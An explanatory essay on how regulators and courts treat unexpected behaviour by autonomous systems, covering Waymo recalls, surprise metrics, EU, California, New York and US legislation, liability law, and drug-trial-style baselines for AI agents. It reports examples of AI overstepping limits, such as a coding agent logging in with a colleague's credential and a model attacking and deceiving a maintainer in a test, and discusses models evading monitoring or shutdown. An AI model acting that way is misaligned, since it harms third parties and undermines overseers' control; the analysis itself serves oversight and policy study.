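In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo after 22 reports of crashes and other unexpected behaviour. Some cars had hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others seemed to have disobeyed traffic signs or signals. The agency was concerned that several of the collisions involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would have avoided, a standard that doesn't depend on what Waymo's staff had expected.

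Waymo improved how its software detected and responded to barriers, and had updated its whole fleet by the end of 2024. In May 2025, it formally recalled 1,212 vehicles that had used the older software, which it linked to 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The collisions injured no one. NHTSA closed the investigation that July. The cars remained at level 4 throughout, and nobody needed to decide whether they had more agency than before.

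A later case shows why the remedy matters more than the surprise. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Austin's school district then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The nineteenth pass could hardly have surprised the district, but it was more worrying than the first because one attempted fix had already failed.

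### How Waymo measures surprise on the road

Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) tried to measure surprise in traffic in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. They used a model trained on real traffic to predict where each road user would be over the next few seconds. The model uses the road layout, the traffic lights and the road user's recent movements to assign a probability to each possible position. The researchers then compared those predictions with what the road user did.

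They found surprisal awkward for this purpose. It gives a score above zero even when the most likely thing happens. It also requires dividing the road into small zones, and the score depends on their size. Halving the length of the zones roughly halves the probability of each one, which adds about one bit to the surprisal of the same manoeuvre.

Their first alternative, "residual information", compares what happened with the most likely outcome:

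residual information = log₂ [P(most likely outcome) ÷ P(actual outcome)]

The size of the zones cancels out once they are small enough. In this invented example, the model predicts what the car ahead will do at a junction.

| What the car does | Probability | Surprisal | Residual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight on | 0.90 | 0.15 bits | 0 bits |
| Turns right | 0.09 | 3.5 bits | 3.3 bits |
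| Stops dead | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 6.5 bits |

The two measures differ more when many outcomes are equally likely. The random whole number had 10 bits of surprisal but has no residual information, because no other number was more likely.

The score also depends on how uncertain the model's prediction was. Suppose the prediction of a car's sideways position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. A car 1.5 metres from the most likely position scores 6.5 bits. If the standard deviation were 1.5 metres, the same position would score only 0.7 bits.

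The researchers' other measure, "Antithesis", compares two predictions about the same future moment, made before and after the road user's latest movements. It counts only outcomes that were unlikely under the earlier prediction and are more likely under the later one. If a car on a motorway is indicating, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the indicator off. Neither would count, because both were already expected. Sudden braking would count, and Antithesis can detect it early because braking changes the car's predicted position before it has much effect on its current one.

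Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied the measures to two events that Waymo vehicles had recorded. In one, a driver cut in front of another car, and in the other, a driver stopped abruptly during a right turn. Two hand-picked events can show that the method is workable, but not how often it would raise false alarms. In both events, Antithesis peaked higher when the researchers compared against an older prediction, so anyone who set a threshold would also have to fix the age of that prediction.

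Like the proposed CENTRY monitor, this method compares behaviour with a stated model rather than relying on a supervisor's feelings. The score depends on the traffic the model was trained on, so a manoeuvre that is normal in Naples might score highly under a model trained on Phoenix traffic.

A high score doesn't mean that a driver did anything wrong. Someone who brakes hard for a pedestrian will justifiably surprise a driver behind who can't see the pedestrian. The researchers therefore suggest combining surprise with closeness to a collision when identifying dangerous encounters. They also point out that some surprising events, such as an unexpected stop on a parallel road, don't matter to a particular driver.

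They propose using the measures to evaluate automated vehicles as well as human drivers. The measures would show how predictable a robotaxi is to the people around it, which its operator may not know. For example, Waymo's engineers might expect one of their cars to pause before every left turn, while the drivers behind it are surprised and have to brake.

### Could AI agents have levels too?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief published by the think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes five levels for AI agents based on the British approach to vehicles. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments. Agents at levels 1 and 2 do narrow tasks under close supervision, while a level 5 agent decides what to do and does it with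 very little human involvement.

The levels are meant to help courts decide who should have prevented a harm. As users lose control, more responsibility moves to developers. The brief is inconsistent about level 3. Its summary says responsibility begins to move to developers there, but its later analysis leaves users mainly responsible up to that level.

Interface treats unpredictability as a problem of proof. Someone who sues over an accident usually has to show that the defendant could have prevented it with reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The proposed levels don't depend on how predictable an agent is. An agent that needs approval for every payment is at a lower level than one that can spend without it, even if the first agent's requests are more surprising.

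The brief acknowledges that if less control always meant less liability, people could avoid responsibility by choosing the most independent agent available and leaving it alone. It therefore recommends that users remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and supervising it where they can. The brief's approach is also meant to encourage developers to add approval steps that keep their agents at lower levels, where the developers would face less liability.

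Under the British Act, a vehicle's authorisation lists its automated features, states whether each one needs a user-in-charge, and specifies the locations and circumstances in which it passed the test. It also names a company responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. The Act does not contain five levels, and is less like a graded scale than the brief suggests. Interface recognises that AI agents have no comparable authorisation scheme, and that there was little evidence of how well the British one would work.

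The larger difficulty in applying vehicle rules to AI agents is that driving is a fairly well-defined job. Every vehicle has to stay on the road, obey the signals and avoid hitting things, and regulators can compare it with a competent human driver. A general AI agent might book a holiday and then rewrite a payroll program. Regulators have no single competent person to compare it with, and a standard that suits one task may be wrong for the next.

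An AI agent's operating domain is also hard to limit. A robotaxi can check whether it is still inside the mapped part of Phoenix, but an agent with a web browser can reach an unfamiliar service in one click. The engineer's coding agent was working in a project folder when it found a colleague's credential, and nothing marked the limits of where it was supposed to work.

Taking over from an AI agent can also be slower than taking over from a car. A driver who gets enough warning can look up, see the road and steer, but an engineer who interrupts an agent after three hours may need another hour to understand what it has done. Stopping is usually a good response for a car, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished.

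Surprise is harder to calculate for an AI agent than for a car. In a plain-language summary of the Waymo research, Dinparastdjadid (2023) suggests that avoiding surprise could help with AI safety and alignment in general, and that the method would work wherever researchers can train a model to make predictions. A driving model predicts positions, and a metre means the same thing for every car. Computer commands are harder to compare, because two can look quite different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and have opposite effects.

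These problems are much smaller for an agent with a narrow job. Suppose an online shop uses one only to approve refunds of up to £50 in its own payment system. A regulator could authorise it for that task and that system, require a named company to maintain it, and treat a login anywhere else as a departure from its domain. The company would have to report such a login whether or not it surprised the shop's owner.

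## How do AI laws and liability rules treat behaviour that nobody expected?

If the shop's refund agent logged in somewhere it shouldn't, the shop would currently be subject to rules much more general than a permit for one task. AI laws determine which systems are subject to special duties and which incidents companies must report, while liability rules determine who pays for harm. Hardly any of these rules depend on whether an operator was surprised, but many depend on foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person in a given position should have anticipated, regardless of what the actual person expected.

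### Autonomy in the definition of AI

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and is taking effect in stages. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's recitals, its explanatory introduction, describe autonomy as some independence from human involvement. A completely predictable system can therefore meet the autonomy part of the definition.

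A system needs little autonomy to meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a system that produces an output by itself has enough, even if a person types in the data. The system doesn't have to learn after deployment, because the Act specifies only that it "may" adapt.

The requirement to infer excludes more software. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions without having learned from data. It falls outside the definition even though it can surprise its opponents. A spam filter that learned from examples is covered, even if it never surprises anyone. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could still decide that the chess program counts.

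New York uses nearly the same words. Its amended law on advanced models (New York State Senate, 2026) covers systems that vary in their "level of autonomy" and have "explicit or implicit objectives". The version it replaced, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase from an older international definition. A system that pursues an end nobody gave it is hard to fit under the 2025 wording, but the 2026 wording doesn't specify where objectives come from.

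Meeting the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system brings few duties by itself. Whether a system is "high-risk" depends mostly on its use, such as ranking job applicants or acting as a safety component in a machine. The strictest tier for general-purpose models is "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can add other models using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion covers autonomy, along with the model's range of tasks, its ability to learn new ones and the tools it can use. Others include the number of parameters and registered users.

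A model's autonomy can therefore help put it in a stricter tier, but operator surprise isn't one of the criteria. A surprising incident could still prompt a review, because the Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission when it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU.

The Act's rules on human oversight require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A supervisor's surprise is a reason to look more closely at the system and perhaps stop it, but it does not change the system's risk category.

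### Changes that the provider planned

A high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

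Suppose a provider sells a system that ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' choices. The documentation allows the weight given to work experience to rise or fall by up to 10%, and explains why the system will still meet the Act's requirements within that range. A shift of 8% needs no new assessment, even if it surprises every recruiter who uses the system. If the system starts to favour certain postcodes, the provider probably needs a new assessment, because the documentation didn't cover that change and it could introduce discrimination.

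The Act's rule on substantial modification is the closest it comes to a surprise criterion, but the rule uses the provider's written expectations instead of the operator's memory. It also covers changes to a system, not new behaviour by an unchanged one. The engineer's coding agent borrowed a login without altering itself, so the borrowing would not be a substantial modification even if the agent were high-risk.

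### Reporting incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its legislative findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), name malfunctions as well as malicious use as possible sources of catastrophe. A California State Assembly analysis lists loss of control among the reportable incidents, but only when it causes death or bodily injury. Developers have 15 days to report, according to a California State Senate press release, and the law creates no new liability for harm.

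New York's RAISE Act originally had a broader definition. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the whole article, including the list of incidents.

| | Text of 2025 | Text as amended in 2026 |
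|---|---|---|
| Model acting "other than at the request of a user" | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Not listed in those words, but covers escape of the model's parameters and critical failure of controls | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring | Not listed separately | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit it |
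| Scale of harm the law is concerned with | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The dropped wording about a user's request resembled operator surprise, but a request is easier to check than an expectation. The wording was still ambiguous, because the engineer asked for a working test and never mentioned her colleague's login, so the agent's use of the login could be seen as either requested or unrequested. If every step the user didn't request counted, an agent's ordinary web searches would have counted too. The requirement for evidence of an increased risk of critical harm would have excluded the searches, and almost certainly the use of the login.

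New York's new list is closer to California's, which makes reporting simpler for companies subject to both laws, but it would exclude some incidents that could serve as useful warnings. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer in the British test, it injured nobody, and the person it deceived was a stranger, not its developer. Companies would probably not have to report such an incident under the amended text. The state might still learn of related risks, because large developers must regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

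The amended text also excludes some surprises, because it requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", and one kind of reportable incident is harm from such a risk. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property by a route nobody could have foreseen, and no one is hurt. Its developer could argue that the risk was not foreseeable, so it has nothing to report. The state could answer that cyberattacks by AI models were foreseeable in general. They would be arguing about how broadly to describe the event when the state most needs the information.

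The New York text doesn't define "loss of control". The EU's 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under that description, one surprising act doesn't count as loss of control if the operator can still stop and correct the model.

New York's law defines one kind of catastrophic risk as conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This definition avoids the question of whether the model has intentions. But theft usually requires an intention to keep what one takes, so a court would also have to imagine what the hypothetical human intended. Otherwise it would treat a model that copied a file by mistake the same as one that copied it to sell.

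### Two bills in Congress

One bill names unpredictability directly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario". An AI system is in one if it:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
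- alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity"

The last item is a catch-all and the only one that mentions harm. An agent that unpredictably deleted one company's files might not qualify, since "harmful to humanity" suggests something much larger. The bill doesn't specify who must have been unable to predict the behaviour, so two people with different expectations could disagree about whether the same event qualifies.

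The other items cover far smaller events. The engineer never intended her agent to use a colleague's account, so the agent arguably went beyond its intended scope when it borrowed the login. The phrase "designers or operators" is also hard to apply, because the two may intend different things. If a hospital uses a general chatbot to sort patients, against the developer's wishes, the chatbot exceeds the scope its designers intended but does what its operator wants.

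The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so these definitions would not put a system in a stricter category. They would affect what the Department of Energy counts when it tests those systems and collects data on how likely they are to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes loss of control and attempts at it. Unless testers also record severity, a model that often oversteps in trivial ways could be rated more likely to cause an incident than one that rarely misbehaves but tries to disable its shutdown mechanism when it does.

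The bill's definition of AI refers to "human-defined objectives". Read literally, that might exclude a system that had replaced its assigned goals. A court would be unlikely to read it that way, though, because the list above includes unintended goals.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as AI that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and rules.

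The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece opposing the bill, quotes the general test as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of the listed characteristics are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

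These five traits are capacities, so a model could have one without surprising anybody. They are also broad. *Reason* points out that the sponsors described today's models as able to hack computers and automate research, which would make those models illegal. The sponsors might accept that result, since they want to stop advanced development, but a ban on "modifying its own functions" could also cover a small agent that edits its settings with permission.

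Sanders cited unpredictability in arguing for the bill. According to Roll Call, he told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the technology industry didn't know where AI might go next. This claim about the technology's future may be a good reason to slow down, but an inspector couldn't use it to decide whether a particular model belongs in a category.

An individual who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", Sanders and Casar wrote in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that predates the bill's introduction. According to Reason, the penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer that had never tested whether its model could deceive people might therefore claim that it wasn't reckless because it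 was unaware of the risk.

### What a reasonable person would have foreseen

Many claims for accidental harm depend on negligence. In Britain and the United States, the person harmed generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. Omar's sincere surprise at the borrowed login would not settle whether the harm was foreseeable. Similarly, surprise would not excuse a commander for not reading her drone's test results.

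People can usually be held liable for harm even if the exact course of events was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy took a lamp to the hole and it fell in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. Two years earlier, in the *Wagon Mound* case, the Privy Council had held that a ship's operators were not liable when oil they had spilled caught fire in Sydney Harbour, because a reasonable person would not have foreseen that oil on water would burn.

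The outcome of a case can therefore depend on how broadly the court describes the event. It was hard to foresee that the agent would find this colleague's credential in this file and use it to open the test database, but easy to foresee that an agent that can read credentials might use them, at least once researchers had published tests showing it. A description as broad as "something may go wrong with the software" would make every event foreseeable and the test useless. Waymo's researchers had a similar problem when their surprise scores changed with the size of the zones they drew on the road.

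Foreseeability also changes as people learn, so a company can be excused for not foreseeing a type of event at most until the industry hears about one. A laboratory that tested a model's hacking skills in early 2026 might have argued that an attack on an outside company was unforeseeable. After that summer's incidents, the same argument would be very weak.

Some legal questions depend on what a particular person believed, and a computer can't supply that belief. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two parties' software had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange had cancelled the trades, and to justify this it needed to show that the trader, B2C2, knew the other side was trading by mistake. The majority considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time he wrote it onward,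 and ruled against the exchange.

That approach suited software that always gave the same output for the same input, but it is less helpful for a language model that chooses trades using rules its developers didn't write.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause some harms for which nobody could be blamed. In his view, people are responsible only for what they can control, and controlling a machine requires being able to predict what it will do. A machine that learns in use can change the rules it acts on. Its manufacturer and operator can't predict its behaviour, even in principle, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame either. Matthias thought society would have to accept the responsibility gap or give up such machines, which he considered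 unrealistic.

He paid particular attention to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards it gets. If the system keeps exploring after deployment, mistakes are part of how it learns, and the manufacturer can't remove them all in advance without also removing its ability to adapt.

This is a real change from machines whose designers wrote every rule, but it doesn't follow that nobody was in control just because nobody could predict the act. A casino can't predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, yet it controls the stakes and can estimate its losses over a year. A company can likewise limit what a learning machine can reach, supervise it, or decide not to use it. *Hughes* suggests that predicting the kind of harm is often enough for liability.

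A person can also be responsible for choosing something unpredictable. Under the common law, the keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, which means that he must pay even if he was not at fault and the attack was unusual. A dog's owner was traditionally strictly liable only if she knew or had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. The law thus treats some unpredictability as a reason to hold people liable more readily, whereas Matthias thought that it would let them escape liability.

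Matthias could reply that making a tiger's owner pay is different from blaming her. If a company tested its machine thoroughly, limited its access and supervised it well, having to pay compensation for a freak accident wouldn't show that anyone had acted wrongly. That part of the responsibility gap remains, but people also cause accidents for which nobody deserves blame. The absence of blame doesn't show that the machine has agency or that the victim should bear the loss.

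### Unexpected behaviour as a product defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive closes much of the financial gap for consumers. It expressly covers software. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

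A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. According to the recitals, the expectations that count are those of the public at large, not those of the individual buyer. A buyer who expects her robot lawnmower to injure her cat can still claim if it does, and a buyer who expects it to cut the grass perfectly can't claim that it is unsafe because it misses some.

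Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias's argument would have excused the manufacturer because it could not predict the behaviour, whereas the recitals treat that unpredictability as part of a risk the manufacturer chose to sell.

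Unexpected behaviour can help a claimant. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. If a robotic lawnmower drives through a fence on a dry afternoon, its owner may not have to explain how the software failed. The presumption depends on how the product behaved, so the court doesn't need to decide whether the lawnmower had a goal. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption.

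One defence covers some unexpected defects. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states may remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

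Courts will have to decide how far this defence helps makers of learning systems. Suppose a household robot learns over several months to open a gas valve. Perhaps no test could have revealed that particular habit, but engineers knew long before the sale that a robot with no limits on its learning could pick up dangerous habits. The defence therefore depends on whether the defect is the particular habit or the lack of limits. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the second reading, but recitals only guide interpretation.

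The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury and damage to certain property and data, but not for damage to property used only for professional purposes. The shop couldn't use it to recover wrongly paid refunds, and the engineer's employer couldn't claim for a damaged database. Both would have to rely on their contracts or on national rules about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

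### When a defendant blames the AI

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's advice. The tribunal described this as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay.

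California has since limited this kind of defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Canadian tribunal reached a similar result without such a law, so AB 316 may mostly confirm what courts would have decided anyway, but claimants at least no longer have to argue the point.

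Under AB 316, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to act as it did, but other defences remain, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can still argue that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the harm. The law treats an agent's independence and the unexpectedness of the harm as separate issues, although people often confuse them when they say an agent acted on its own.

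The distinction would matter to the engineer if her colleague suffered a loss and sued in California. She couldn't blame the agent, but she could argue that nothing in its documentation suggested it would look for credentials, or that the employer was at fault for leaving the colleague's login in a shared file.

### Claiming ignorance and claiming foresight

Any rule that considers what a company expected gives the company a reason to adjust its account of what it expected. It gains by claiming that nobody could have known if surprise excuses it from paying damages, or by claiming that it knew all along if surprise adds duties.

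A developer may truly not know how its system will behave because it chose not to find out. If it expects test results to count against it in court, it may test less or ask its staff not to write the results down. The traditional rule for dogs creates the same incentive, since an owner who avoids learning whether her dog bites is less likely to be held liable. An objective standard of foreseeability helps because a court can decide that a reasonable developer would have tested. But courts partly judge what is reasonable by what others in the industry do, so if every developer avoids the same test, each one's ignorance looks more reasonable.

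Reporting rules have a similar problem. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer therefore cannot delay reporting until it is certain, but one that seldom reads its logs may not learn enough for the period to begin.

A provider's claim to have foreseen a change is more dangerous where a rule exempts planned changes. The provider of the recruitment system could try to write that its product "may adjust any weighting to any extent". The AI Act makes this harder because the documentation must describe how the system will continue to comply after the changes, and nobody can show that a hiring system will remain fair under every possible weighting. New York also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith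 and they were reasonable at the time.

The same company might tell its regulator that it expected a behaviour and tell a court that it didn't. Suppose its agent does something odd that causes £1 million of harm, and the regulator requires a £200,000 audit after any behaviour missing from the company's written baseline. If both claims succeeded, the company would pay for neither the audit nor the harm.

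If the same baseline counts in both places, the company has to choose. The table shows its expected yearly cost with and without a rule that excuses it from damages when it is surprised.

| What the company does | Surprise excuses it from damages | It always pays damages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the behaviour out of its baseline | £20,000 | £120,000 |
| Lists the behaviour | £100,000 | £100,000 |
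| Lists it and spends £30,000 to halve its probability | £80,000 | £80,000 |

When surprise excuses the company, its cheapest choice is to stay silent about the behaviour. It then risks paying only for the audit, and spending £30,000 on prevention would save it just £10,000. A larger audit bill would change that choice only if it rose above £800,000, at which point the audit would cost nearly as much as the harm. When the company always pays damages, its cheapest choice is to list the behaviour and make it less likely.

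Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for an accident that no amount of care would have prevented, and a small developer might abandon a useful product because it can't afford the insurance. Strict liability also works only if the victim can identify the company and the company has the money. If an agent working for a firm with £50,000 in the bank causes £1 million of harm, the victim bears most of the loss, and the firm had little reason to spend £30,000 on prevention.

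## How could regulators measure surprise fairly?

A company that has to use the same written baseline with its regulator and in court can't change its account of what it expected. But somebody still has to decide whose expectation the baseline records, when they must write it, how much detail it needs, and how large a departure matters. Drug regulators have had to answer these questions for clinical trials, where patients who are already ill often develop new symptoms and doctors need to know which ones to report.

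### What counts as unexpected in a drug trial

The sponsor of a drug trial, usually a drug company, gives the doctors an "investigator brochure" that describes what it knows about the drug. Under the US rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, a harmful event is unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, or lists it only in a less specific or less severe form than the doctors observed. If the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If it mentions only strokes, a particular kind of stroke is unexpected because it is more specific.

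Under this definition, a reaction is expected if the brochure lists it and unexpected otherwise, whether or not it surprised the doctor.

The sponsor can't make every harm count as expected by listing all the harms it can imagine. *Annex III Safety Reporting*, part of the EU's clinical trials regulation, requires it to base its list of expected reactions on events already observed with the drug's active substance, not on what the drug's pharmacology suggests. The US rule similarly treats a reaction as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only for the drug's class. The sponsor also can't add an event afterwards, because the version in force when the event occurred applies. EU guidance recommends updating the list once a year. According to the consultancy Certara, a member state has to approve a new version before the sponsor uses it to decide what to report urgently.

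European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) and its annex set out the steps from an event to an urgent report:

1. The doctor tells the sponsor about a serious event, such as a death or a hospital stay, within 24 hours of learning of it.
2. The doctor and the sponsor consider whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. If they disagree, the sponsor must send the authorities both opinions.
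3. The sponsor compares the event with its list.
4. If the event is serious, possibly due to the drug and unexpected, the sponsor reports it within 15 days, or within seven if it killed the patient or threatened their life.
5. The European Medicines Agency forwards the report to the member states concerned, which assess it together.

These steps do not change the drug's legal category. In the United States, the sponsor can even deny that its report is an admission that the drug caused the harm. An unexpected reaction triggers review only if it is also serious and plausibly linked to the drug. US sponsors must also tell the regulator about a clinically important increase in the rate of an expected serious reaction, meaning one already listed in the brochure.

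Regulators can impose stricter duties later if the reports show a pattern. *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) describes how 56,000 incidents with infusion pumps in the United States between 2005 and 2009 led the Food and Drug Administration to ask for explicit safety cases and to suggest more validation of the pumps' software.

### A written baseline for an AI agent

The same four decisions could be made for an AI agent like this:

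| Decision | Drug trial | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose expectation? | The sponsor's | The developer's for the model's behaviour, and the operator's for the task and permissions |
| Recorded when? | Before the event | Before testing or use, with the model version and settings |
| How much detail? | Named reactions and their severity | Named actions, how often they occur and under what conditions |
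| How large a departure? | An unlisted or worse reaction, or an important rise in its rate | An unlisted or more serious action, or a rate above a limit set beforehand |

Suppose the baseline for the engineer's coding agent includes occasionally reading configuration files that contain credentials. Logging in as a colleague is more serious than reading a file, so it would count as unexpected even though Ruth half expected it. A general warning that language models sometimes overstep wouldn't change this. If the developer had seen such logins in testing and listed them in the baseline with their rate, another would count as expected, however much it surprised Omar. Operators' surprise shouldn't settle the matter, because they are too often wrong about the systems they supervise.

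Developers should also think about harms they haven't seen, which a list limited to observed behaviour would leave out. They could describe those harms in a separate list of hazards, but they would still have to report the first real case.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends forecasting indicators such as safety, because anticipating each step is impractical. For the coding agent, a useful baseline would forecast whether it stays within its permissions, without having to predict every command. The paper also suggests choosing a system together with the model that predicts its failures, so a slightly weaker agent might be the better choice if its failures were much easier to predict.

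*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tried out written "production contracts" for the output of several Claude models. The tests revealed changes between versions that an overall correctness score would have missed, such as writing JavaScript when the task called for Python. In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that a silent infrastructure change may be the cause. Random variation in the output could also explain it, since the trial was small and checked by hand.

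### Scoring the forecasters

A regulator can also check whether the people who wrote a baseline are calibrated, meaning that events they consider 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. If a developer lists 200 behaviours, gives each a 5% chance of appearing in a test and then sees 40 of them instead of about 10, its surprise is probably better evidence about its forecasting than about the agent.

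Surprisal, the measure of Ruth's and Omar's surprise at the login, can score their forecasts too. In an invented test, the agent finds a colleague's credential in 100 sessions and uses it in 18. For someone who gave each login a probability *p*, the average surprisal is:

average surprisal = −[0.18 × log₂ *p* + 0.82 × log₂ (1 − *p*)]

Ruth's forecast of 0.2 scores 0.68 bits, almost exactly the best score a fixed probability could get. Omar's forecast of 0.001 scores 1.80 bits. The score encourages honesty because forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

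It takes many sessions to identify a good forecaster of rare events. If the agent had left the credential alone in the first 50 sessions, Omar would have averaged 0.001 bits and Ruth 0.32, and he would have looked like the much better forecaster. Forecasters must also submit their forecasts before the test, or they can adjust them to fit the results.

### What 0, 3 or 12 cases in 300 runs would mean

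Suppose the baseline prediction is that a coding agent will seek access nobody gave it in under 1% of runs. An outside tester runs the agent on 300 different tasks and counts the runs in which it does so. The third column of the table shows the range of true rates compatible with each result, allowing a 5% chance of error at each end, or only at the top when the count is zero.

| Cases | Observed rate | Compatible true rates | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1% |
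|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.6% | 58% |
| 12 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.4% | 1 in 16,000 |

With no cases, the tester can still calculate an upper limit. If the true rate is *r*, a single run has a probability of 1 − *r* of producing no case, and 300 independent runs have a probability of (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

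(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three" because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. *SignalCount* (2026), on estimating counts in databases, derives a looser version that allows a 10% chance of error, so it uses 2.3 instead of 3. A clean result in 300 runs barely supports the baseline. A claim of under 0.1% would require 3,000 clean runs.

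Three cases are too few to settle the question, so the tester needs more runs. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would produce three or more cases over half the time, but so would one with a rate of 2.5%.

Twelve cases contradict the baseline and should trigger a review, but they don't show why the baseline was wrong. The tester's tasks may have involved more locked files than the developer's, or the developer may have updated the model. The agent may also have sought access only to finish its assigned tasks, so investigators who suspected it of pursuing an unexpected goal would still have to rerun those 12 tasks with different obstacles.

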